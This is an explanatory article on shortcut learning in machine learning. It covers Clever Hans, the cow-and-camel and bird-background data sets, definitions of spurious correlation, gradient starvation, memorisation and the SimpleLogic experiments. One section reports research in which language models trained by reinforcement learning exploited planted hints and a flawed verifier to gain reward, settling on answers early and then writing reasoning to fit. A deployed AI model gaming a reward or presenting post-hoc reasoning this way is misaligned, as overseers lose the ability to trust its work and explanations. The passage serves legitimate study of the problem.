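# Shortcut learning from biased training data, and how the design of data sets exposes or offsets it

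## What a shortcut is and how a data set can teach one

Shortcut learning is a failure of machine learning in which a model reaches the right answers by an easier method than its developers intended. The model learns to rely on a feature that accompanies the correct answer in the training examples. The resulting decision rule, called a shortcut, scores well on data like the training data but fails when the feature no longer accompanies the answer. The intended rule, which is the way of solving the task that the testers want to measure, would still succeed there. Since either rule can produce a high score, the score alone does not show which one a model has learned.

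### Clever Hans

The standard illustration of a shortcut is Hans, a horse that the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited around Germany in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions about arithmetic, spelling, music and the calendar, mostly by tapping a hoof. In September 1904, a commission of 13 people concluded that no tricks were involved. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained Hans's performance in *Clever Hans* (1907).

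Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the numeral on the card, but in 8% of 49 trials when Pfungst held up the card so that nobody present could see the numeral. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated the tests knowing the total.

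So the answers came from the people, and Pfungst next asked how they reached Hans. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, nobody could say in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he was right in 72% of these. Anyone who counted those trials as "unseen" would have concluded that Hans did not need to see the questioner.

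Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After posing a problem, a questioner leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked upwards, too slightly for most onlookers to notice, and Hans stopped. Finally, Pfungst used the signal to produce wrong answers. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results.

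At the exhibitions, the questioner's posture had varied with the right answer. That made posture a confound, a feature that varies with what a test measures, so the score can't be used to tell the two apart. Even a thousand more exhibitions of the same kind would not have helped, because the horse would have kept passing them. Pfungst had to create situations in which the right answer was one number and the questioner's posture indicated another.

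### Cows, camels and the ground they stand on

In machine learning, we can analyse the same problem with exact arithmetic. A model trains on examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, which is the correct answer, such as "cow". A feature is any property of the input, from a single pixel to the colour of the ground. The training distribution gives the probability of each kind of example, and of each combination of features and labels, in training.

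*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery et al., 2018) showed that recognition systems of the time identified cows on alpine pasture but missed or mislabelled them on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) turned this observation into a thought experiment about cows and camels. A data set for it might contain 500 photographs of cows, 475 on grass and 25 on sand, and 500 of camels, 475 on sand and 25 on grass. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" would label 950 of the 1,000 photographs correctly without using any information about the animals.

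- On an in-distribution test, whose examples occur with the same probabilities as those in training, the rule gets about 950 photographs in 1,000 right, or 95%.
- An out-of-distribution test draws its examples with different probabilities. If half of each species stands on each kind of ground, the rule gets 500 right, or 50%, no better than tossing a coin.
- If the backgrounds are swapped, with every cow on sand and every camel on grass, it gets 0%.

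The grass rule's score is the share of animals that stand on their usual ground. A second rule that looks at the animal itself and identifies it correctly 90% of the time on any background would score five points lower than the grass rule on the in-distribution test but forty points higher on the balanced test. Anyone choosing between the two by in-distribution score would wrongly pick the grass rule.

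Researchers commonly pool their data, shuffle it and split it into training and test sets. This hides the problem further, because it almost guarantees that the test data will have the same distribution as the training data. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling discards the record of where each example came from. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on pasture and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that the link between cows and grass is unstable, but it can't be seen once the photographs are pooled.

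Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a data set with the same 95-to-5 split. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land. A standard image network averaged 97.3% accuracy when the four combinations of bird and background were weighted by their share of the training data, but it scored only 60.0% on the worst combination. A rule that used only the background would have scored 95% and 0%. The network had therefore learned a good deal about birds, though it still relied on the background. When the researchers stopped training after a single pass through the data, the two scores were 93.8% and 6.7%, very close to those of the background-only rule.

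Models can learn shortcuts even from huge, varied data sets that nobody made lopsided on purpose. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts in general-purpose models that are trained on such data and answer questions about images. They started from questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had got wrong, picked out errors that a misleading cue seemed to explain (such as an umbrella on a sunny day, which suggests rain), and generated new images with and without the cue. They kept 124 cues, each of which lowered the score of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. OpenAI's o3, which was not used in the selection, scored 29.0% on the original questions, where guessing would give 40.7%, and 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The 29.0% probably exaggerates the effect of the cues, since questions that GPT-4o got wrong may be hard for other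 reasons too. On the simpler generated images with the cue present, o3 scored 50.0%, still far below its usual level.

### Two definitions of a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the most widely used definition of a shortcut, which is a decision rule that works on in-distribution tests but fails on out-of-distribution tests. The paper sorts the possible decision rules for a task into nested sets. Some of the rules work on the training data, and some of those also work on an in-distribution test. Of these, only the intended solution also works on out-of-distribution tests.

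Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate shortcut learning with small pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Nothing in the pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule, and the simple network they trained used position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance once position no longer matched the category.

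Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, define shortcuts in terms of features instead of test results. A task maps a set of input features, F_input, to a set of target features, F_target. The subset F_relevant contains the input features that a solver should use to solve the task as intended. A function c(f, y), running from 0 to 1, measures how strongly an input feature f and a target y are correlated in the data. A correlation, however strong, is spurious if f is outside F_relevant. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

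This wording separates the spurious correlation, which is in the data, from the shortcut, which is in the model. Writers often merge the two, but a data set can contain a spurious correlation that a given model never uses. Why models so often do use one is a question about training. Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish two origins of spurious correlations. Cows spend their time on grass, so the correlation between cows and grass is world-induced, and a representative sample will contain it. If one photographer supplied all the waterbird pictures and signed them, the correlation between signature and label would be sampling-induced, and more careful collection would remove it.

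They reject a rival definition by Ye and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, that a spurious attribute is "non-predictive" of the label. The objection seems right, because if all 500 cows had stood on grass and all 500 camels on sand, the background would have predicted the label perfectly and still been the wrong feature to use. That is the worst case, since the photographs would contain no exceptions for a model to learn from.

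The two main definitions can also disagree about a cue that never fails in any test. Steinmann and colleagues count it as a shortcut if it is not a relevant feature, whereas Geirhos and colleagues count a cue as a shortcut only when it fails in some test. The second definition, which is based on performance, is easier to check. Both depend on what people want from the model. If the task were to sort photographs by habitat, the relevant feature would be the grass rather than the animal's shape.

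### What "spurious" means

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one in which neither variable causes the other. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the term that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, read 287 papers and found a causal definition in 4%. More common reasons for calling a correlation spurious were that it fails to carry over to new data (44%), that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it does social harm (28%), and that a human would not use it (18%). Some papers gave more than one reason.

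Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, distinguish three meanings of "spurious correlation" in research on language. The first is a correlation between a feature and a label that has no apparent reason. The second is a correlation that does not generalise to new contexts. The third and strictest, which they take from Gardner and colleagues (2021), counts every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. Under this definition, each label in a sound data set is equally likely given any word, so p(label | word) = 1 / (number of labels).

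In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The word "cat" goes with contradiction there, and this correlation is spurious under all three meanings, since nothing about cats explains it. The result for "amazing" in a film review depends on the meaning used. Under the first, its correlation with praise is genuine because there is a good reason for it. Under the second, the correlation is doubtful, because "not amazing" and sarcasm reverse it, and the verdict depends on how many failures one tolerates. Under the third, it is spurious. The link between grass and cows is likewise genuine under the first meaning and doubtful under the second, because it has an obvious reason but fails for cows on a beach.

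From here on, "spurious correlation" means a link between a feature and the answer that holds in the data but not for the task in general, which is closest to the second meaning. The choice of meaning matters in practice because someone who uses the third will want to balance every word in a data set, and Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that this would remove useful knowledge.

### Overfitting and contamination

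Two other faults, overfitting and contamination, can also make a score misleading. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur even in new examples from the same source. Contamination occurs when the training data include test questions or their answers. The cow and camel photographs show how each fault differs from a shortcut. The figures below are for idealised rules that guess whenever they have no basis for an answer, and the balanced and swapped tests use photographs that no model has seen.

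| Rule | Training photographs | Test with the same mix | Balanced test | Swapped test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall each training photograph (overfitting) | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The same, after the same-mix test photographs leaked into training (contamination) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Grass means cow (shortcut) | 95% | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Identify the animal (intended rule) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

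An ordinary held-out test reveals overfitting but not contamination. Testing on new photographs from the same source would reveal contamination but not a shortcut, because the grass rule scores 95% on those photographs too. Revealing a shortcut requires test photographs with a different mix of animals and backgrounds.

Real models can combine these faults. The bird classifier trained by Sagawa and colleagues got at least 99.9% of its training pictures right even in the rarest combination of bird and background, but only 60.0% of new pictures in the combination where it did worst. It probably used the background to classify most birds and memorised the exceptions.

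The line between contamination and shortcuts is less clear than the table suggests. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of test questions as contamination, along with exact copies. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) adds a "domain-level" kind, in which the training data come from about the same distribution as the test, as two random halves of one benchmark do. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) also includes new questions written to an old template. In these last two cases the model has seen no test question, but it can learn patterns particular to the source, which is how shortcuts arise. It is therefore clearer to keep "contamination" for the questions and answers themselves, reworded or not.

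Shortcut learning and memorisation are harder to tell apart in a particular model than to define. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) searched the training text of the open language model OLMo 2 for strings from test questions, which finds only verbatim copies. The training data of most other models were not available to search. The paper identified shortcut-solvable questions with one simple classifier, and a stronger one would probably have found more. Its counts of questions found in the training text and of shortcut-solvable questions are therefore both more likely to be too low than too high.

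### Statistical and knowledge-based shortcuts

Shortcuts also differ in where the model's answer comes from. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish two kinds in tests of visual understanding, where a model that can answer without the picture is not demonstrating that understanding. A statistical shortcut uses regularities in the questions and answers. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2", so a model that has learned to answer "2" does well on them without using the video. A knowledge-based shortcut uses facts from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of general text, instead of the material supplied with the question. Asked how tall the refrigerator in a video is, a model can give the usual height of a refrigerator.

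To separate the effect of a test's own patterns from that of a model's prior knowledge, Brown and colleagues gave a language model only the text of each test, without images, and compared its score before and after training on other questions from the same test. On VSI-Bench, the training raised the score by 17.9 points, so the model gained a lot from learning the test's patterns. On the multiple-choice questions of MMMU, which require considerable subject knowledge, the same training lowered the score by 0.7 points. Yet GPT-4o, with no such training, answered 52.3% of those questions correctly without seeing the images, so it must have relied mostly on what it already knew.

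The two kinds of shortcut need different remedies. Balancing the answers to the counting questions would make "2" a poor guess, but it would not stop a model from using the typical height of refrigerators to answer a question about a particular one. To prevent that, the designer needs to include a refrigerator of unusual height or ask a different question.

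## Why training settles on the shortcut

Of the 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, 50 contradict the grass rule, so a model that identified the animals would fit the training data better than one that used the ground. Networks trained on such data often rely on the background anyway because of how training proceeds.

A network computes its output from the input using adjustable numbers called weights. The loss measures how far its outputs are from the right answers. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how quickly the loss would fall as each weight changes, adjusts each weight by a small amount proportional to that rate, and repeats this many times. It never compares complete rules. The network starts relying on a feature early if using it lowers the loss quickly, which depends on both how strongly the feature appears in the input and how reliable it is.

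### The first steps of training

Logistic regression, one of the simplest models that learn this way, shows the effect in numbers. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means "cow" and a negative one means "camel". The right answer is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The intended feature always equals the right answer. The shortcut is either +3 or −3, and its sign is right for 90% of the photographs.

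Let m be the score multiplied by the right answer, so that m is positive when the model is right. The usual loss for one example is ln(1 + e^−m). Each example then pulls on a weight with a strength of 1/(1 + e^m) times the size of the feature, upwards if the feature has the right sign and downwards if it has the wrong one. With both weights at zero, m is zero for every example and 1/(1 + e^m) is 0.5. The first gradients, with the sign that lowers the loss, are:

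- for the intended feature, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- for the shortcut, 0.5 × (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3) = 1.2

The less reliable feature has the larger gradient purely because of its size. At size 1 its gradient would be 0.4, and it would exceed the intended feature's gradient only above size 1.25.

The table shows the model's progress when each training step changes the weights by the full gradient. "Ordinary" examples are the 90% that agree with the shortcut, and "exceptions" are the 10% that contradict it.

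| Steps taken | Intended weight | Shortcut weight | Gradient on intended weight from ordinary examples | Gradient on intended weight from exceptions | Total gradient on shortcut weight | m for an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 1.200 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.015 | 0.096 | −0.243 | −3.1 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.056 | 0.068 | −0.035 | −0.75 |
| 10 | 1.53 | 0.48 | 0.044 | 0.047 | −0.010 | +0.10 |

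After one step, the shortcut contributes 3.6 to the score and the intended feature 0.5. The model already gives the right answer a probability of 98% on ordinary examples, so their contribution to the gradient on the intended weight has fallen from 0.450 to 0.015. Most of the remaining gradient comes from the exceptions, which the model now gets wrong with high confidence.

This particular model recovers because it has only two weights, so it can fit the exceptions only by relying more on the intended feature and less on the shortcut. By the tenth step it classifies every example correctly.

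Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) proved in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the recovery is very slow on this kind of task. The shortcut's contribution to the score, relative to the intended feature's, shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time. A stronger correlation makes it shrink more slowly. In the worked example, the shortcut weight settles near 0.37, where the pulls of the ordinary examples and the exceptions cancel, while the intended weight keeps growing logarithmically. The shortcut still contributes about 17% as much as the intended feature after 1,000 steps, and about 8% after a million.

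They also tested whether the number of ordinary examples alone matters in neural networks. They made two copies of each image in a set, adding a cue that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the rest by ten to one. Any rule that fits the balanced set also fits the enlarged one, but the networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the cue, both for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs.

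### Predictivity and availability

The worked example describes the shortcut with two numbers, 90% and 3. These correspond to the properties that Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call predictivity and availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label. Availability is whatever makes a model more likely to use a feature than its predictivity alone would justify. Hermann and colleagues varied availability by amplifying a feature, as in the worked example, and by "nesting" it, or passing it through layers of nonlinear transformation that a network must undo to recover it.

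Some reliance on a shortcut can be statistically sensible, because two imperfect features may together predict better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data, and defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that classifier's reliance. In the data they generated, the intended feature had 90% predictivity. The networks favoured the shortcut when it was equally predictive but more available, and with enough amplification they favoured it even when it was less predictive. For a shortcut with 85% predictivity and 64 times the amplification, the bias grew as the researchers added layers to the network.

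Networks without nonlinear units showed little bias. Hermann and colleagues derived a formula for the difference in networks with one hidden layer (a single layer of units between input and output). A linear network is equally sensitive to both features whatever their amplification. A network with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type that outputs zero for negative inputs, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ rises with its predictivity. At 90% predictivity μ is 1.28, and at 85% it is 1.04, so the network would be more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification was more than about 1.24 times that of the other.

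The formula uses several approximations and assumes a very wide network, so the exact threshold matters less than the trade-off. It also describes the end of training, by which point the linear model in the worked example would have lost its early bias towards the stronger feature.

The area a feature covers in a photograph may be one source of its availability. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The network favoured the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. They also used the pictures of birds pasted onto land or water. As the background became more predictive in training, the network's accuracy on birds over the "wrong" background fell much further than the best possible classifier's. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each raised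 accuracy on these pictures. This is good evidence that the background's availability causes part of the problem, in addition to its correlation with the label.

### Simplicity bias

A feature can also be easy to use because the rule that turns it into an answer is simple. For example, a single colour threshold separates white swans from bears and fails only for polar bears. A rule based on shape would almost always be right, but it would be far more complicated. Training tends to find the simpler rule, which is known as simplicity bias. Researchers have often credited this bias with helping networks perform well on new data.

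*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that classifies as well as that feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if all high values of the feature mean "yes" and all low values mean "no", but six if the values alternate between "yes" and "no" in seven bands.

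Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, proved that a one-hidden-layer network trained on data with one simple and one complex feature relies almost entirely on the simple one, even though each feature predicts the label perfectly. The theorem covers one artificial data set, whose complex feature has three bands. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later gave a more general definition of simplicity bias and a more general proof for networks of this depth.

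Shah and colleagues extended the finding to deeper networks in experiments. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a vehicle, so that a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy, and swapping the vehicles at random did not change their output. Yet one of these networks could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy, so it could learn the feature it did not use.

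In the most telling experiment, the researchers made the simple feature less reliable, so that it predicted 95% of the labels, while each of the complex, seven-band features predicted all of them. Six small networks trained on this data scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, and about 50% when the researchers scrambled the simple feature. When trained on data without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%. Adding the simple feature therefore lowered their accuracy, even on test data from the same distribution as the training data. The six networks trained with the simple feature scored at least 98.4% on their training data, more than that feature alone allows, so they must have fitted many of the exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new examples.

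### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature a network ends up using, and gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism for why it then fails to learn the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. The second row of the table above shows the mechanism. Once the shortcut had fitted the ordinary examples, they contributed almost nothing to the gradient on the intended weight, even though every one of them contained the intended feature.

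Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave this a formal definition. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the data, and z_j* the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0,

that is, if making feature i stronger leaves the network less responsive to feature j. They proved that this happens between two features of unequal strength when the examples mix the two. The proof applies to two-class problems and to very wide networks, which behave almost like linear functions of their weights.

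Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the whole book by learning to follow the arrows. The positions still contain everything needed to learn chess, but once the arrows have brought the loss to zero, the network has no gradient left to learn from. They conclude that the harm comes from learning nothing else, not from learning the arrows.

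In one experiment, a network learned to separate handwritten digits from 0 to 4 from digits from 5 to 9, with each digit coloured red or green. Colour matched the label for 80% of the images in one half of the training data and 90% in the other, but for only 10% of the test images. The network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test, compared with 73.0% for a network that saw the digits in grey.

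This experiment is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks, because the researchers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the shape of the digit could predict at most 75% of them. Colour predicted the labels better in training, so even a learner with no bias would have used it. Similarly, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can lower a linear model's loss on an in-distribution test.

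The second experiment does not have this flaw, since the intended feature is the hair itself. The task was to tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the roughly 162,000 training photographs, or 0.85%, show blond men. An ordinary network averaged 94.6% accuracy but scored 40.4% on the worst combination of hair colour and sex. When Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs, which keeps examples the network already fits contributing to the gradient, the worst score rose to 83.2%. Evidently, the network could learn more about hair than it did in ordinary training.

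### How memorisation completes the failure

Starvation alone can't explain how a model that relies on the shortcut reaches zero training error. The exceptions to the shortcut keep changing the weights until the model gets them right, and in the worked example this eventually led it to learn the intended rule. But every real photograph has details that no other photograph shares, so a large network can instead fit the exceptions by linking those details to the right answers.

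To represent this, suppose the training set has 100 photographs, 10 of them exceptions, and give each a private feature that is zero in every other photograph. This feature has size 10, to stand for many small details added together. The first gradients on the two shared features are still 0.5 and 1.2. But after three steps the model gets all ten exceptions right, mostly through their private features, and the exceptions then have less effect on the shared weights. After ten steps the intended weight is 0.98 and the shortcut weight is 0.81.

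A new exception has no private weight to correct its score, which is about −1.4. The model without private features gave such an exception +0.10 at the same stage. Longer training doesn't fix this, because the weights approach a fixed proportion in which the shortcut counts 1.7 times as much as the intended feature. The final model gets 100% of its training examples right, 90% of new examples with the same mix, and none of the new exceptions. If the private features had size 7 or less, memorising would be harder and the model would learn the intended rule after long training.

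In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) compared training on data with and without random noise particular to each example. The shortcut was right 90% of the time and five times as strong as the intended feature. Without the noise, the model learned the shortcut first and then moved to the intended feature. With the noise, it reached zero training loss but failed on new examples where the shortcut was wrong.

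A theorem also establishes a version of this result for linear models trained on very large samples. The model classifies all its training examples correctly whether or not they contain example-specific features. It relies only on the intended feature when those features are absent, but its answers to new examples almost always follow the shortcut when they are present. The proof for the shortcut case requires the noise to have many dimensions and the shortcut to be strong enough for the model to learn it first.

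Larger models can memorise more. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied overparameterised models, which have more than enough parameters to fit every training example. They trained models of increasing size, giving the rare combinations of label and cue extra weight in the loss. In the table, "worst" means the combination on which a model made the most errors.

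| Data | Model | Worst training error | Worst test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA hair colour | Smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA hair colour | Networks large enough to fit everything | 0% | over 60% |
| Birds on backgrounds | Best small model | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Birds on backgrounds | Models large enough to fit everything | 0% | 42.4% or more |

In both cases, average test error fell as models got larger, so anyone who looked only at the average would have chosen the larger models. Without the extra weight on rare combinations, models of every size did badly on them, so being small doesn't by itself keep a model from using the shortcut. With the extra weight, ignoring the exceptions adds more to the training loss, so a small model has to rely less on the shortcut, but a large model can memorise the exceptions and keep using it.

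A large model could learn the intended rule and memorise only the examples that the rule gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours whichever solution needs less memorisation. In one simulation, they generated 3,000 points with noisy intended features and a clear shortcut that 300 of the points contradicted. A model using the shortcut had to memorise those 300 exceptions. The best rule based on the intended features alone would have got about 16% of the points wrong, leaving about 480 to memorise. The large models used the shortcut, and their worst-group error levelled off at about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the researchers made the exceptions as common as the ordinary points, larger models did better on every group.

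A theorem about linear models shows that the shortcut solution needs weights whose total squared size grows with the number of exceptions to the shortcut, while for any solution that uses only the intended feature, that total grows with the size of the whole data set. The training it covers converges to the solution with the smallest weights, which favors the shortcut when exceptions are rare. The theorem assumes extreme conditions, with no more than about one exception in 2,000 examples, so it establishes that the mechanism exists but not how common it is.

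In that account, the shortcut has an advantage because the intended feature is noisy. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that relying on the shortcut can require smaller weights even when the intended feature is never wrong. They observed that a classifier needs larger weights to separate a larger set of images, probably because larger sets contain more hard cases. A model can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for the many ordinary examples and the intended features only for the few exceptions. They proved that the classifier must rely more on the shortcut as the weights needed for the exceptions shrink relative to those needed for the whole set. The proof assumes that the weights grow with the size of the set, which they confirmed only by experiment.

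Bayat and colleagues also found direct evidence of memorisation in image networks. They estimated how much a network's confidence in the right label for a training picture depended on having trained on that picture. In the data set of birds on backgrounds, the dependence was greater for rare combinations, such as waterbirds on land, than for common ones. A network that had learned to recognise waterbirds would have depended less on the individual pictures.

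A model can memorise examples and still learn the intended rule. In a separate simulation, Bayat and colleagues trained models to fit a curve through noisy points. When the example-specific features were weak, the model learned the curve and used those features only to fit the noise. When the features were ten times stronger, the model memorised the points and learned the curve only partly.

### Shortcuts planted in reinforcement learning

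The theorems so far concern linear classifiers, networks with one hidden layer, or very wide networks that act almost like linear functions of their weights. The evidence for deeper image networks is experimental, and none of the proofs covers large language models. Training data for language models can also offer shortcuts. In the SimpleLogic experiments, for example, the number of rules in a logic problem helps to predict the answer. Since 2025, researchers have also studied shortcuts in a newer form of training.

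In reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, a model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program called a verifier checks the answer, and training raises the probability of the kinds of response that pass. A shortcut can come from the problems or from the verifier. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, planted both kinds of shortcut in the training of three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one setting, the number printed with each mathematics problem, apparently its place in a list, was the correct answer. In the other, the verifier accepted any answer that was correct or divisible by 5, a design taken from Wang and colleagues (2025).

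In both settings, training continued until the model earned more reward than a comparison model trained without the flaw. When the researchers removed the hint, the model trained on numbered problems did worse than the comparison model, and it also failed when the number was misleading. Its reward had risen during training because it got better at using the hint.

Both planted rules are highly available. Copying a number is simpler than solving a problem, and about one whole number in five is divisible by 5, so even a poor guess sometimes earns a reward. Something like starvation may follow, because the training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. Once the shortcut makes every answer pass, the model has no differences to learn from. The experiment did not test this explanation, however, and because the researchers planted the flaws, it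 can't show how often such flaws occur in ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of the shortcut in the model's reasoning. They interrupted the reasoning after each step, forced the model to answer, and measured how concentrated its probabilities were on particular answers. Models using a shortcut tended to settle on an answer early and then write out reasoning that led to it.

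For one of the models, a detector based on this pattern identified shortcut answers in mathematics with an F1 score of about 0.90 in both settings. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of shortcuts found with the share of flagged answers that are shortcuts. GPT-4o, which read only the written reasoning, scored 0.62 for the numbered problems and 0.60 for the flawed verifier. However, the detector had an advantage because its threshold was tuned on labelled examples. The labels for the numbered problems are also imperfect, because an answer counted as a shortcut if it was right with the hint and wrong without it. This can happen by chance when a model solves a problem only some of the time.

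### A proposed gradient signature

If shortcuts form through the gradients of particular examples, those examples might be recognisable during training. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose two signs of a shortcut example. Its gradient points in a different direction from the gradient that would improve performance on a separate validation set, and more of its gradient comes from the words of the final answer than from the reasoning before it.

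The original two-weight version of the worked example shows why the first sign could be informative. The validation set in this case is one where the shortcut is right only half the time, and alignment is the cosine of the angle between two gradients (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions). At zero weights, the alignment with the validation gradient is 0.32 for both ordinary examples and exceptions. After one step of training, it is −0.79 for an ordinary example and almost exactly 1 for an exception. So the sign appears only after the model has begun to rely on the shortcut, and it depends on having validation examples that the shortcut does not fit.

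Cao and colleagues combine the two signs into a score, reduce the influence of high-scoring examples, and remove parts of their gradients. They tested the method on three artificial tasks, using a very small language model with 3.2 million parameters. In one task, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number is at least 5. In training, 70% of the examples followed the shortcut rule and 30% the true rule. On test examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, average accuracy was 19.4% after ordinary training and 87.9% with the new method.

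There are reasons to doubt the explanation for this large gain. The complete method detected shortcut examples with an F1 of 0.64. A simple filter that removes examples the model finds easy scored higher, at 0.69, but reached only 54.6% on the same test, so better detection can't account for the improvement. One step also seems to work against the stated aim. When an example's alignment with the validation gradient is below 0.3, the method removes the part of its gradient that lies along the validation gradient. If the alignment is small but positive, this removes the part that would have helped.

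The results also vary within the paper, where a comparison of settings lists 74.2% instead of 87.9% for the same values. Every validation example followed the true rule, so the method had clean examples of the intended behaviour. Developers of large models often have no such examples, because they don't know which shortcuts their data contain.

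## Logic problems whose statistics predict the answer

An image network that fails on unusual photographs may have lacked the capacity or the examples to do better. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) ruled out both explanations for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained it on logic problems that a simple procedure always solves. They proved that BERT could carry out this procedure, and any problem of this kind had some chance of appearing in the training data. BERT scored almost perfectly on new problems from the same source but failed on many generated another way.

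### The problems and the procedure that solves them

Each problem in their collection, SimpleLogic, consists of facts, rules and a query. A small one might be:

- Facts: Alice is brave. Alice is calm.
- Rules: If angry and brave, then dull. If brave, then eager. If brave and calm, then friendly.
- Query: Is Alice friendly?

The answer is "true", because the facts satisfy both conditions of the third rule. For the query "Is Alice dull?" the answer would be "false", because nothing shows that Alice is angry, and whatever the facts and rules can't prove counts as false.

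The intended rule is forward chaining. The solver starts with the facts, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. The depth of a provable query is the number of rounds needed to derive it, so "friendly" has depth 1. For an unprovable query, depth is how far back a solver must trace the possible proofs before they all fail.

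Each SimpleLogic problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, with up to four rules per adjective and one to three conditions per rule. Depths range from 0 to 6. The sentences follow a fixed template and the adjectives have no meaning, so general knowledge doesn't help. Van den Broeck, one of the paper's authors, says in his talk *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?* (2023) that there are still about 10^360 possible problems.

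BERT is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It processes text in layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention passes information between words. To prove that BERT has enough capacity, Zhang and colleagues designed weights with which the first layer parses the text and each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. Attention gives each condition of a rule a value of at least 0.8 if the condition has been proved and at most 0.2 if it hasn't. No value exceeds 1, and rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy conditions that are always true. The sum s of the three values is therefore at least 2.4 if every condition holds and at most 2.2 if any fails. The layer then computes

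10 × [ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)],

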